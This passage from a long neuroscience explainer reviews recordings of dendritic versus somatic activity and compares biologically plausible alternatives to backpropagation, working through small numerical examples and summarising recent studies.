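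Goetz, Roth and Häusser (2021), in *Active dendrites enable strong but sparse inputs to determine orientation selectivity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with another detailed model that they had matched to recordings from living animals. In their model, dendritic spikes largely determined when the cell fired. A few strong synapses, sometimes only one, could trigger a dendritic spike, and the strongest 1% of synapses controlled which visual features the cell responded to. The two studies use different measures of the neuron's output, voltage in one and spikes in the other, and make different assumptions about its input. Nobody has measured all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, so a simulation can only show what dendrites would do if the modeller's guess about those inputs were right.

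### How to record from a dendrite

Researchers can attach a glass electrode to a dendrite in a living animal, but only at a point or two, so they have to use light to follow several branches at once.

Calcium imaging relies on a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, which flows into a dendrite when the voltage rises far enough to open calcium channels. The signal is strong but slow, and only indirectly related to voltage. In *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019) calibrated the signal in brain slices by measuring calcium and voltage together. Voltage changes too small to cause a dendritic spike produced almost no calcium signal. Spikes at the soma produced a clear signal in the dendrite when they came at 200 a second, but not at 50 a second. Calcium imaging can therefore make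 a neuron look more unified than it is, because it mostly shows large events, which tend to spread.

Calcium imaging can also make a neuron's branches look more independent than they are. Calcium channels respond so steeply to voltage that a small voltage difference between two branches can become a large difference in calcium. Calcium also spreads less than voltage does. In a tenth of a second it diffuses about 2 micrometres, while voltage spreads about 200. Some of the calcium comes from stores inside the cell rather than through the membrane. O'Hare (2022) deleted a gene in single CA1 cells, which increased release from these stores. The place preferences of the apical dendrites then matched the soma's much more closely, so part of the usual mismatch depends on calcium release inside the cell.

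Voltage imaging uses an indicator, a protein that sits in the membrane and changes brightness with the voltage. It is fast enough to show single spikes and can also show smaller voltage changes that calcium imaging misses. But a spike lasts about a millisecond and changes the indicator's brightness by only around 10%, whereas a calcium event lasts about 100 milliseconds and can double the brightness of a calcium indicator. *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* (Keijser and Sadeh, 2026) cites an experiment in which voltage imaging needed light 28 times as intense as calcium imaging on the same microscope. Such strong light destroys the indicator, typically limiting recordings to several minutes. Movement and blood flow also change the brightness.

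Light that scatters from one branch into the image of another makes their activity look more alike, while random noise makes identical activity look different. A good study has to measure both errors.

### Evidence that dendrites and soma act together

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded calcium in layer 5 cells of the visual cortex of awake mice. They compared 156 pairs of sites, each made up of a soma and a point on its apical dendrite about 360 micrometres away. More than 80% of the events at either site had a counterpart at the other. The unmatched events were small, so about 97% of the activity, weighted by event size and duration, occurred at both sites together. Showing the mice films or letting them run increased the activity but didn't change the correlation between the sites.

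This is evidence against the idea that branches often act alone, but not against active dendrites. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues conclude from their calibration that dendrites generate their own spikes all the time, usually along with the soma. Dendritic spikes can trigger bursts at the soma and vice versa, and calcium imaging at 15 frames a second is too slow to show which came first.

In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded voltage at the soma and several dendrites of the same cell up to 1,000 times a second. They studied layer 2/3 cells in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Voltages rose and fell together across the branches. For branches more than 300 micrometres apart, the correlation was 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 when the mice were awake and quiet. At most about 9% of a branch's signal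 came from stray light.

Noise lowers these correlations. The team calculated that two branches with identical voltages would show a correlation of at most about 0.94 under anaesthesia and 0.85 in awake mice. Dividing the measured values by these limits gives true correlations of very roughly 0.8 and 0.6. So distant branches share much of their activity, though a fair amount is independent in awake animals.

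None of the brief events that appeared in a single branch triggered a spike at the soma. These events occurred 3.25 times a minute in awake mice and 0.67 times a minute under anaesthesia, while about 77 spikes a minute travelled from the soma into the dendrites of awake mice. The dendrites' channels mostly affected these backward-travelling spikes. In distant branches, the first spike of a train was about half as large as later ones, and spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds into the train were slightly larger than those that followed. Wong-Campos and colleagues propose that this pattern makes accelerating bursts especially good at changing synapses, so the channels would contribute more to learning than to adding up inputs.

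Puffs of air on the whiskers produced a different kind of event, a rise in voltage that lasted a few hundred milliseconds and spread across the apical dendrites. It may be an NMDA spike, although prolonged input could also explain it. If it is an NMDA spike, the dendrites do amplify their input, but together rather than independently.

A control experiment in the same study weakens the case for unity. When the researchers used light to excite a single branch, the voltage change stayed mostly in that branch. The branches are therefore electrically separate to a considerable degree, and their voltages change together mainly because they receive similar input, as neighbouring cells in the cortex also do. But the mice were sitting quietly or unconscious, and a task that sends different signals to different branches could make their voltages diverge.

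Voltage recordings from CA1 cells of mice running through a virtual environment gave similar but slightly more complex results. Two or three electrical compartments (the lower dendrites, the soma and the apical dendrites) accounted for most of the activity. Fast dendritic spikes almost always began as spikes travelling back from the soma. These spikes sometimes set off slower events in the apical dendrites, which then made the soma fire in bursts.

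Cornejo and colleagues examined much smaller signals in anaesthetised mice, imaging voltage in individual spines while an electrode recorded from the soma of the same cell. When the soma was at rest, 80% of the events they detected in spines produced little or no signal there. On average, an estimated 23 millivolts in the spine fell to 15 in the adjoining dendrite and 0.6 at the soma. With a passive cable of the same length, about 2.7 millivolts would have reached the soma. Inputs that arrived together, however, produced a measurable change at the soma.

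The paper suggests that this favours coincident or clustered inputs, as the two-layer description would predict. But an ordinary weighted sum would also need many inputs at once. If each adds 0.6 millivolts, 25 of them add 15, which is typically enough to reach the threshold. The experiment shows that a single synapse has very little influence, but not whether neighbouring synapses have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

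### Evidence that dendrites can differ from the soma

The strongest evidence for independence comes from CA3, another region of the hippocampus. Some of its pyramidal neurons are "place cells", which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Noguchi, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons*, imaged voltage in the dendrites and somas of these cells while mice navigated a virtual environment for water rewards. They describe the dendrites as "multiple independent computational units", whose activity can match the soma's or differ from it depending on the task.

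In familiar surroundings, activity in the dendrites and soma generally matched. When the researchers moved the reward, the soma quickly adjusted its activity, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern (UT Southwestern, *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests*, 2026). When they changed the whole environment, the most distant dendrites responded to new locations first, and the soma and nearby dendrites adopted the same pattern later (Mesa, *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, 2026). Dendrites that had been active together during the task also stayed coordinated while the animal rested.

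This design has an advantage over comparisons between studies because the cell type, indicator and microscope stayed the same. The difference between a familiar and a changed setting must therefore come from the task or from what the animal had learned. Noise also cannot easily explain why dendrites lagged behind the soma after one change and led it after another.

These results are weaker as evidence of computation. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told Mesa that some of the apparent independence could come from the surrounding network, because CA3 cells connect so densely to one another. Suppose one branch receives input from cells that already respond to the new environment, and another from cells that don't. The two branches will differ even if each passively relays its input. The soma could then change later because more of its inputs had changed, without any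 influence from the distant branch.

The layout of CA3 makes this a serious possibility. CA3 cells connect to one another mainly on branches at middle distances from the soma, while the farthest apical branches receive input from the entorhinal cortex, outside the hippocampus. If the entorhinal input changed first in a new environment, the farthest branches would too. Disabling the dendritic channels of a single CA3 cell in an otherwise normal network would test this. If its distant branches still changed before the soma, the timing would have come from their inputs. Attila Losonczy, who led the study, says the mechanism is still unknown and must involve some flexible way of connecting groups of synapses to the soma and disconnecting them.

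Scientific American quotes another outside neuroscientist, Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, who suggests that "a neuron itself is already a neural network". The recordings partly support this analogy. They show that parts of one cell can carry different signals, as hidden units do, but not that each part transforms its input in a way the soma then uses.

Other recordings from the hippocampus give more mixed results. Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, studied the same type of cell with calcium imaging while mice learned to find rewards in two virtual corridors. Dendritic events generally coincided with events at the soma, but their sizes were less closely related farther from the soma, especially beyond about 100 micrometres. A small share of events were much larger in the dendrite than at the soma, so they probably started there.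 The soma often became more active for a while after these events, though not at any particular location. Moore, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-cellular population imaging tools reveal stable apical dendrites in hippocampal area CA3*, also used calcium imaging and reported stability that fits with dendrites keeping an old pattern.

The best evidence that dendritic activity affects the soma comes from the cortex. In *Dendritic computation for abstract rule-based flexible decision-making*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained mice to judge whether a tone was high or low. The boundary between the two moved without warning, so the mice had to infer it from their rewards (Jiang and Zheng 2026, *China Science Daily*). In layer 5 cells of the auditory cortex, the apical dendrites mostly carried information about the current rule, the soma mostly about the sound, and both about the animal's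 choice. Inhibiting the dendrites with light weakened the choice signal at the soma.

Because this experiment intervenes on the dendrites, it supports a causal claim that recordings alone can't. But a single threshold unit could also do the task. If five tones are numbered 1 to 5 by pitch, and r is 0 when the boundary is 2.5 and 1 when it is 3.5, then a unit that fires when the pitch minus r is greater than 2.5 always gives the right answer. For tone 3, the difference is 3 under the first rule, so the unit fires, and 2 under the second, so it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues describe the cells as combining rule and sound nonlinearly, and they may well do so, but a weighted sum would be enough for the task.

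Two studies of layer 5 cells in the frontal motor cortex of mice also link dendrites to changing rules. *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* reports that activating cells that inhibit the tuft, the branches at the far end of the apical dendrite, impaired relearning after the rule changed but left behaviour the mice had already learned intact. The inhibition also reduced bursts at the soma, so the result could also mean that the tuft simply supplies excitation the cell needs for learning. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* reports that the tuft distinguished between sensory cues more sharply than the soma did.

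### Do the results conflict?

| Study | Cells | What the animal was doing | Signal | Dendrites and soma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues | Layer 5, visual cortex | Watching films, running or resting | Calcium | About 97% of activity shared |
| Wong-Campos and colleagues | Layer 2/3, touch cortex | Sitting quietly or under anaesthesia | Voltage | Largely shared |
| Balind and colleagues | CA3 | Navigating for rewards | Calcium | Mostly together, less so with distance |
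| Noguchi and colleagues | CA3 | Navigating as rewards or surroundings changed | Voltage | Together or apart, depending on the task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Layer 5, auditory cortex | Judging tones by a changing rule | Two-photon imaging | Different information, choice in both |

Cell type can't fully explain why some studies emphasize independent branches and others synchrony, since both groups include CA3 and layer 5 cells. Whether a study measured voltage or calcium doesn't explain it either. Calcium signals should exaggerate the differences between branches with similar voltages, yet in CA3 the voltage study put more weight on independence and the calcium study put more on synchrony.

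Differences in task are the most promising explanation for the differing results. Dendrites and soma mostly matched when animals rested, watched films or explored a familiar place, and differed when a reward, a rule or an environment changed. This fits what Wong-Campos and colleagues found when they excited single branches. If branches are partly separate and usually receive similar input, their activity should differ when their inputs differ, which is likely when the animal's situation changes. But no published comparison has tested the same layer 2/3 cells at rest and during a change of rule, so the explanation is still a guess for those cells.

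Brain state also affects how closely activity in the dendrites is tied to activity in the soma, and the effect differs between cell types. According to earlier work that Wong-Campos and colleagues cite, the anaesthetic isoflurane decouples activity in the apical dendrites from activity in the soma in layer 5 cells but not in layer 2/3 cells. In layer 2/3 cells, rapid eye movement sleep decouples calcium signals in the apical dendrites from those in the soma.

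Some of the disagreement looks real. Two groups imaged voltage in CA1. One found that almost all fast dendritic spikes began at the soma, while the other reported in 2026 that isolated dendritic events were common. Both agree that dendrites follow the soma less closely farther away from it, so the groups may have sampled different branches or counted events differently. An earlier electrode study concluded that fast dendritic spikes in the visual cortex start locally, but it had to infer where they began because it didn't record the voltage at the soma at the same time.

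### What follows for point neurons

If dendrites and soma usually act together, a point neuron is a good approximation for most purposes. The dendrites' channels would still shape the cell's responses, but suitable weights, time constants and a single output curve could represent their effect, as in Ujfalussy's formula. The simulated neuron's ability to compute ten-bit parity would then show what the cell could do under ideal inputs, but a brain might seldom use that ability. The filtering of spikes that travel back into the dendrites would matter mainly for models of learning, because it affects which synapses change.

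If the apical dendrites carry rules or context while the soma carries sensory input, a point neuron leaves out something that affects behaviour. A unit with two or three compartments would capture most of it, a much smaller change than modelling dozens of branches per neuron. A modeller could also use two ordinary units for each neuron, one for the apical dendrites and one for the soma. That network could produce the same behaviour, but anyone comparing it with a brain would have to count the pair as one cell. Most recordings capture spikes, so they would not directly show the activity that the dendritic unit represents.

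If dozens of dendritic branches each transform their own inputs and the results determine when the cell fires, the branch should be the unit of comparison. This outcome would most undermine the usual match between one neuron and one artificial unit. The recordings from CA3 come closest to supporting it, but they don't yet show that the branches' separate activity affects when the soma fires.

If the differences between branches come from the network, a model made of point neurons could still produce the right spikes, as long as it has the right connections. But it would not reproduce the voltage in each branch, which matters if synapses there change according to the local voltage. A point neuron has one voltage for all its synapses, so it can't represent a distant synapse that strengthens while the soma is silent.

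## Do brains learn the way deep networks do?

The strengths of a neuron's synapses come largely from experience, and so do the weights of an artificial network. A change in one connection affects the outcome only through the cells or units that come after it, so it is hard to work out which connections to change. This is called the credit assignment problem. Deep networks solve it with backpropagation, but nobody knows how brains solve it.

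### Backpropagation with two weights

The smallest network that shows the problem has one input x, one middle unit h and one output y, and leaves out the function f:

h = w₁·x and y = w₂·h

Let x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, so that h = 0.5 and y = 1. Suppose the target t is 0. Half the squared error is then

L = ½(y − t)² = 0.5

Backpropagation calculates how fast L changes as each weight changes, starting from the output:

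1. As y rises, L changes at a rate of y − t, which is 1.
2. As w₂ rises, y changes at a rate of h, which is 0.5. The correction for w₂ is therefore 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
3. As h rises, y changes at a rate of w₂, which is 2. As w₁ rises, h changes at a rate of x, which is 1. The correction for w₁ is therefore 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

A direct check gives the same result. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 raises y to 1.02 and L to 0.5202, an increase in L of about 0.02, or twice the change in w₁. The training algorithm subtracts a small fraction of each correction from its weight. With a fraction of 0.1, w₁ becomes 0.3, w₂ becomes 1.95 and the output falls from 1 to 0.585.

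A larger network repeats the third step for every layer. Each unit gets an error signal δ:

δ = f′(z) × (w·δ summed over all the units it sends to)

Here z is the unit's total input, f′(z) is the slope of its function f at z, and each w is the weight from the unit to one of the units in the next layer. The correction for a weight is the δ of the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. One sweep from the output back to the input gives the corrections for all the weights, however many there are, which is the main reason engineers use the method.

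### Why brains would struggle to do this

The correction for w₁ has w₂ as a factor. In a brain, w₁ and w₂ would be two synapses on different cells, possibly in different areas, and no known mechanism carries the strength of one to the other. This is the weight transport problem, which Stephen Grossberg described in 1987. Francis Crick's 1989 critique in *Nature* made the case against backpropagation in the brain widely known. Crick pointed out that the error would have to travel rapidly backwards along the axon, from its synapses to the cell that sent the signal, which he thought very unlikely.

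The cortex has many connections that run from later areas to earlier ones, and these could carry errors. But the error signal for h is w₂ times the output error, so the feedback connection would have to match the strength of the forward one, even as that strength changed.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys these and other objections, including one about timing. A deep network computes its output, stores the activity of every unit, and only then sends the error back. The activities x and h are needed to calculate the corrections, but by the time the error arrives, a brain may be receiving a new input.

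Another objection is that errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. A neuron could signal an error as a departure from a baseline, so that 10 spikes a second means no error, 15 a positive one and 5 a negative one. Or one group of cells could signal positive errors and another negative ones. Either is possible, but a theory has to include the scheme and show that it works. Spikes are also a problem, because the formula needs the slope f′(z), and an all-or-none response has no useful slope. This seems the least serious of the objections, since a cell's firing rate changes smoothly with its input.

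The last objection concerns learning through time. To train a network with loops, engineers treat each moment as another layer and run backpropagation from the end of the sequence to the beginning. If a network processes a five-second sentence in steps of 10 milliseconds, the algorithm has to store 500 states and go through them in reverse. There is no evidence that brains can replay their detailed activity backwards like this to correct their synapses.

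### Feedback that does not copy the forward weights

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the feedback weights don't have to match the forward weights. In their method, feedback alignment, the error travels back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually adapt to them.

The two-weight network shows how this can work even when the feedback weight has the wrong sign. Suppose the feedback weight is −1 instead of 2. The correction for w₁ is then −1, so w₁ rises when it should fall, and the output at first gets worse, going from 1 to about 1.69 if the steps are small. The correction for w₂ is still right because it depends only on the output error and h, so w₂ keeps falling until the output reaches 0. If the target were −1, w₂ would keep falling to about −0.44, which has the same sign as the feedback weight. Once w₂ turned negative, w₁ would move in the right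 direction too.

Random feedback removes the need for weight transport but none of the other obstacles, and it trains deep networks poorly. A better option is the Kolen–Pollack method, in which the feedback weights also learn. Each forward weight and its matching feedback weight receive the same changes and decay slightly at every step, so any difference between them fades. If the two weights start at 2 and −1 and decay by 1% per step, their difference shrinks from 3 to about 1.1 after 100 steps and to 0.02 after 500.

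A third approach, the weight mirror, uses noise. If a random fluctuation of 0.1 in h changes y by 0.2, the ratio shows that w₂ is 2. A feedback synapse that strengthens when the two cells fluctuate together, as in Hebb's rule, can therefore come to match w₂. In the original version, the network alternated between learning its task and measuring its weights. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) removes the separate measurement by using noise that the network already needs to operate. This is relevant to brains because neurons are already noisy.

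Researchers have also tried sending the output error straight to every layer. In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) use a fixed rule to give each middle unit the error of one output. If a network sorts pictures into ten categories, unit 23 gets the error for category 3 and unit 24 gets the error for category 4. Their network also follows Dale's principle by keeping excitatory and inhibitory units separate, which networks trained with random feedback normally don't do. It needed about four times as many weights as an ordinary network of the same width.

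None of this deals with timing. Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025), in *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, simulated feedback alignment in continuous time, with activity and weights changing together rather than in separate phases. The networks learned as long as each error overlapped in time with the input that caused it. If an input lasts 200 milliseconds and its error arrives 50 milliseconds late, they overlap for 150 milliseconds, and for the rest of the time the synapse pairs the input with the wrong error. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, they don't overlap at all. Networks that passed the error back layer by layer tolerated less delay the deeper they were, because the delays added up. The simulations were very small, using inputs such as digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, but the need for overlap should apply to any circuit that learns from delayed errors.

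### Predictive coding and equilibrium methods

Predictive coding replaces the backward sweep with a process of settling. It began as a theory of vision, in which each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the one before it and the prediction errors travel on. To learn, the network fixes its input and its output at the correct values and lets everything in between adjust to reduce the total squared prediction error. For the two-weight network this total, which modellers call the energy, is

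E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂h)²

With x fixed at 1 and y at the target of 0, E is lowest when h = 0.1. The middle unit's activity is then 0.4 below the 0.5 predicted from its input, and the output is 0.2 below its predicted value of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Each weight changes by the receiving unit's prediction error times the sender's activity, scaled by the learning rate. Before scaling, the change is −0.4 × 1 = −0.4 for w₁ and −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02 for w₂.

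Everything that determines the change in w₁ is now present at that synapse. The weight w₂ still affected that change, because the output's prediction error had to reach the middle unit multiplied by 2 for h to settle at 0.1. Predictive coding therefore makes the weight change local to the synapse but still needs matching forward and feedback weights. It also takes time to settle, and it typically pairs each neuron with its own error neuron, which would be hard for a developing brain to arrange.

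Predictive coding is closely related to backpropagation. If the predictions stay at their original values (0.5 for the middle unit and 1 for the output) while the errors settle, the errors become −2 and −1. The weight changes are −2 and −0.5, which equal the corrections from backpropagation with the sign reversed. Several theorists have proved versions of this result for larger networks. But the assumption that predictions stay fixed is artificial, and without it the two methods give different weight changes.

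Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, also relies on settling but pushes the output only slightly towards the target. The network settles once without the push and once with it. The difference between the two states, divided by the strength of the push, gives the weight changes. With the energy above, a push of 0.1 moves h from 0.5 to about 0.367, which gives a correction of 1.33 for w₁. A push of 0.01 gives 1.90, and the correction approaches the true value of 2 as the push shrinks.

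Equilibrium propagation is free of weight transport, as the survey by Al Mubasher and Awad says, in the sense that no separate circuit copies the weights. However, a standard network of this kind has an energy to minimise only if its connections are equally strong in both directions, which is much the same requirement. The method also needs two distinct phases, and a very small push would be hard to detect in a noisy brain.

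### Changing the activity before the weights

Target-based methods give each layer a target activity instead of an error. In target propagation, the network learns an approximate inverse of each layer and uses it to work backwards from the output, calculating what the activity of the middle units should have been. In the two-weight network, the output is 0 only if h is 0, so 0 becomes the target for h and w₁ changes to bring h closer to it. The feedback connections must learn the inverse, but they don't have to copy the forward weights.

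Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that predictive coding is a method of this kind. They think the shift in activity before the weights change is central to the method, whereas other researchers had treated it as a nuisance when trying to imitate backpropagation. They call the method prospective configuration, because the network first takes on the activity it should have after learning and then changes its weights to make that activity last.

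Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose a middle unit receives the sight of the river and sends signals to two outputs, sound and smell. All the weights are 1, so the bear expects both at a strength of 1. The correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation reduces the weight from the sight to the middle unit, which both outputs share, so the expected smell falls too.

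In prospective configuration the middle unit first settles, at 2/3. The smell output is now too low, so the network strengthens its weight while it weakens the one for sound. If the learning rates are such that the shared weight falls from 1 to 2/3 in both cases, the bear's expectations after one lesson are:

| | Sound (should be 0) | Smell (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 1 | 1 |
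| After backpropagation | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Prospective configuration still damages the correct expectation somewhat, but less than backpropagation does. Song and colleagues found similar advantages in simulations that resemble an animal's circumstances. Networks using prospective configuration learned faster than those trained by backpropagation when they had to update their weights after every example, alternate between two tasks, or cope with categories that kept changing. The gap in learning speed widened as the networks got deeper. A network trained by backpropagation usually averages the corrections from many examples, which an animal can't easily do.

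They also reanalysed experiments on people. In one, volunteers moved a stick while a force pushed it one way if the background was blue and the other way if it was red. After this training, a single trial with a red background but the "blue" force changed how they later behaved with a blue background. The volunteers seem to have inferred from the force that they were in the blue situation, and learned about that situation as a result. A small network trained by backpropagation didn't do this. The unit for the blue situation was inactive on that trial, and backpropagation multiplies the correction by the unit's activity, so the correction was zero. In the predictive coding network, the force activated that unit before the weights changed.

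This is good evidence that the brain works out what is going on before it learns, as earlier statistical models of these experiments assumed. It is weaker evidence against backpropagation, because the comparison used networks in which activity runs one way. A network with loops can change its activity in response to feedback even if backpropagation set its weights.

### Error signals in the apical dendrites

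A neuron has to keep its teaching signal apart from its ordinary input, or learning would interfere with what it computes. Pyramidal cells could do this because feedback mostly arrives at the far end of the apical dendrite, away from the sensory input. In a 2018 model by João Sacramento and colleagues, local inhibitory cells learn to cancel the expected feedback, so whatever remains in the apical dendrite is the error. The lower synapses then change in proportion to that error. Forward and backward signals can flow at the same time, so the model doesn't need the separate phases that backpropagation uses.

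von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, go further and call dendritic compartments a necessary condition for powerful local learning without phases. Their argument is that a useful teaching signal must be specific to one neuron and as fast as its activity, so the natural place to hold it is inside that neuron. "Necessary" seems too strong, however, because a separate error neuron could hold the signal and send it to the cell that needs it. That would still require the cell to distinguish the error from its other inputs, but a small network of point neurons might manage this too.

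Separate error neurons may work better than errors constructed in the dendrites. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a model of the cortex with two populations of pyramidal cells in each area, one for ordinary activity and one for errors. They trained it to imitate randomly generated networks with up to five areas, and it did about as well as an artificial network trained by backpropagation. Two models that construct errors in the dendrites did worse once errors had to cross more than two areas. One of them did worse because imperfect cancellation by its inhibitory cells left false errors in the dendrites.

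The five-area task was too hard even for backpropagation, so the clearest evidence is for three and four areas. To save computing time, Max and colleagues gave the feedback connections a noisy copy of the forward weights, assuming that a noise-based rule like the weight mirror would have learned them. The model's error neurons can also fire at negative rates. The team acknowledges that it doesn't address signed errors, and suggests separate populations for positive and negative ones. There is independent evidence for error neurons, since cells in the upper layers of the cortex respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in many areas and species, but cells can respond this way without driving learning in their neighbours.

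The same circle of researchers has proposed a way to learn through time without replay. *From brains to AI*, an account of a 2026 study by Ellenberger and colleagues from the European neuroscience infrastructure EBRAINS, attributes this to neurons anticipating their own near-future output. In the models, the firing rate depends on u + τ·du/dt, where u is the voltage, τ is the membrane's time constant and du/dt is how fast the voltage is changing. If τ is 20 milliseconds and a new input will eventually raise the voltage by 10 millivolts, then after 10 milliseconds the voltage has risen by only 3.9 millivolts, but it is climbing by 0.3 millivolts per millisecond, and 3.9 + 20 × 0.3 is about 10. The neuron's output therefore reflects the final voltage straight away, which keeps errors roughly in step with the activity they refer to.

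Another method, e-prop, gives each synapse a fading record of its recent activity, called an "eligibility trace", and combines it with a learning signal that arrives later. It has trained spiking networks to recognise speech sounds and play simple video games, though not as well as backpropagation through time.

### How well the alternatives scale

Learning rules that work on small problems often fail on large ones. Researchers usually test them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. The figures below come from Al Mubasher and Awad, except for the last row, which is from Yamada and colleagues.

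| Method | Test | Accuracy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random feedback | ImageNet | About a quarter of backpropagation's | |
| Target propagation | ImageNet | Failed | |
| Kolen–Pollack | ImageNet | 76.1% | 77.1% for backpropagation |
| Weight mirror | ImageNet | 76.6% | 77.1% for backpropagation |
| Product feedback alignment | ImageNet, smaller network | 69.3% | 69.7% for backpropagation |
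| Equilibrium propagation | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | Near backpropagation on shrunken ImageNet pictures |
| Direct errors with Dale's principle | CIFAR-10 | 61.7% | 69.1% for random feedback without it |

The best results come from methods whose feedback weights end up close to the forward weights or, in product feedback alignment, whose feedback paths have much the same effect. A synapse could therefore learn the right strength without copying it, so weight transport is no longer a strong argument against backpropagation in the brain. But these methods still use separate phases and signed errors, and the methods that avoid more of the objections have mostly worked only on smaller problems. Song and colleagues tested predictive coding only up to CIFAR-10, where it beat backpropagation in the networks they tried. Dendritic Localized Learning, a recent rule inspired by dendrites, works with modern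 designs including transformers, but only on CIFAR and small subsets of ImageNet.

Learning rules that use no error signal are further behind backpropagation. In the best-known, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if its input arrives up to about 20 milliseconds before the cell fires, and weakens if it arrives just after. Experimenters have measured this in real synapses. A network of 6,400 excitatory cells that learned this way recognised 95% of handwritten digits, an easy test. Spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients, a form of backpropagation, have reached 85.65% on ImageNet.

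Backpropagation also has advantages unrelated to brains. Computer chips are good at the large matrix multiplications it requires, and engineers have spent decades adapting network designs to it. The ranking of learning rules can also change with the task. When Yamada and colleagues taught simulated bodies to move, their method scored 5,494 on a two-legged runner against 3,520 for backpropagation, but it trailed backpropagation on a simulated humanoid and in an open-ended game. So a rule's poor score on photographs is a fairly weak reason to doubt that it explains how the visual system learns.

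### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite roles

If the brain has anything like backpropagation, neurons should receive different teaching signals depending on how they affect the outcome. This is hard to test because nobody knows what a given neuron contributes to a task like playing the piano. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by assigning the contributions themselves. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the figures that follow are from the 2025 preprint.

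In each of six mice, the team chose 8 or 10 layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. They randomly assigned half to a group called P+ and half to P−. A computer subtracted the average activity of P− from that of P+ and used the difference to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. The mouse got a drop of sugar water if the pattern reached the horizontal within 28 seconds. The mouse therefore had to make P+ more active relative to P−. The two groups lay mixed together in the same piece of cortex, so raising activity across the whole area wouldn't help.

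The mice learned, succeeding in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The P− neurons became less active, while the P+ neurons stayed roughly as active as they were originally.

Throughout, the team used calcium imaging to record each neuron at two points on its apical dendrite, one low down as a stand-in for the soma and one nearer the tuft. Most events occurred at both points, as in other calcium recordings, so the researchers compared their sizes at the two points. They fitted a line to all of a neuron's events and measured how far each one lay above or below it. If an event of size 10 at the soma usually comes with one of size 8 in the dendrite, a dendritic event of size 9 instead counts as amplified by 1.

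They then compared moments when the pattern was turning towards the target with moments when it was turning away. A single signal broadcast to all neurons would have the same effect on both groups. Instead the groups differed in opposite directions:

| Average dendritic amplification (in standard deviations) | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |

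The pattern appeared in all six mice, and it held when the team considered only neurons whose somas were equally active in both situations. The differences are small, about 0.15 standard deviations, so the signal would have to be averaged over many events to guide changes in a synapse reliably.

To test whether the signals matter, the team used light in other mice to activate inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which act on the apical tufts. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice didn't learn. Their success rates were 51% in the early period and 56% in the later one, neither reliably above the 50% expected by chance. However, the light also cut the rate of events at the somas to about a fifth. The team recalibrated the task so that the quieter neurons could still reach the target, but quiet neurons have fewer chances to change their synapses, so the general loss of activity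 could partly explain the failure to learn.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that the cortex has teaching signals specific to individual neurons, or at least to groups with the same role. Mark Harnett, who led the study, told MIT that it is the first biological evidence of such learning in the cortex. The finding removes the common objection to backpropagation that the brain couldn't deliver signals that precise.

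The experiment is not evidence of backpropagation itself, because it doesn't test whether errors pass back through several layers, the part that Crick found implausible. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, with no second synapse between them and the result. The output was the average of one group of four neurons minus the average of the other, so each neuron had a weight of +0.25 or −0.25.

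The signals also tracked changes in the error instead of the error itself. If the pattern moves from 40 degrees off target to 30, backpropagation would use the remaining 30-degree error, while the dendrites reflected the 10-degree improvement. Francioni and colleagues note that their results could also fit target propagation. They found the same opposite signals in neurons that had no assigned role but whose activity resembled that of P+ or P−. Backpropagation gives no signal to a unit with no influence on the outcome, although some of these neurons may have influenced the P+ and P− neurons through their connections.

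Alternatively, the dendritic signals may guide the neurons' activity from moment to moment without changing any synapses. Apical dendrites do carry other information. According to *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, activity in the tuft in the frontal cortex of mice consistently started at the signal to move, while activity at the soma varied more in its timing.

### Dopamine and other rivals

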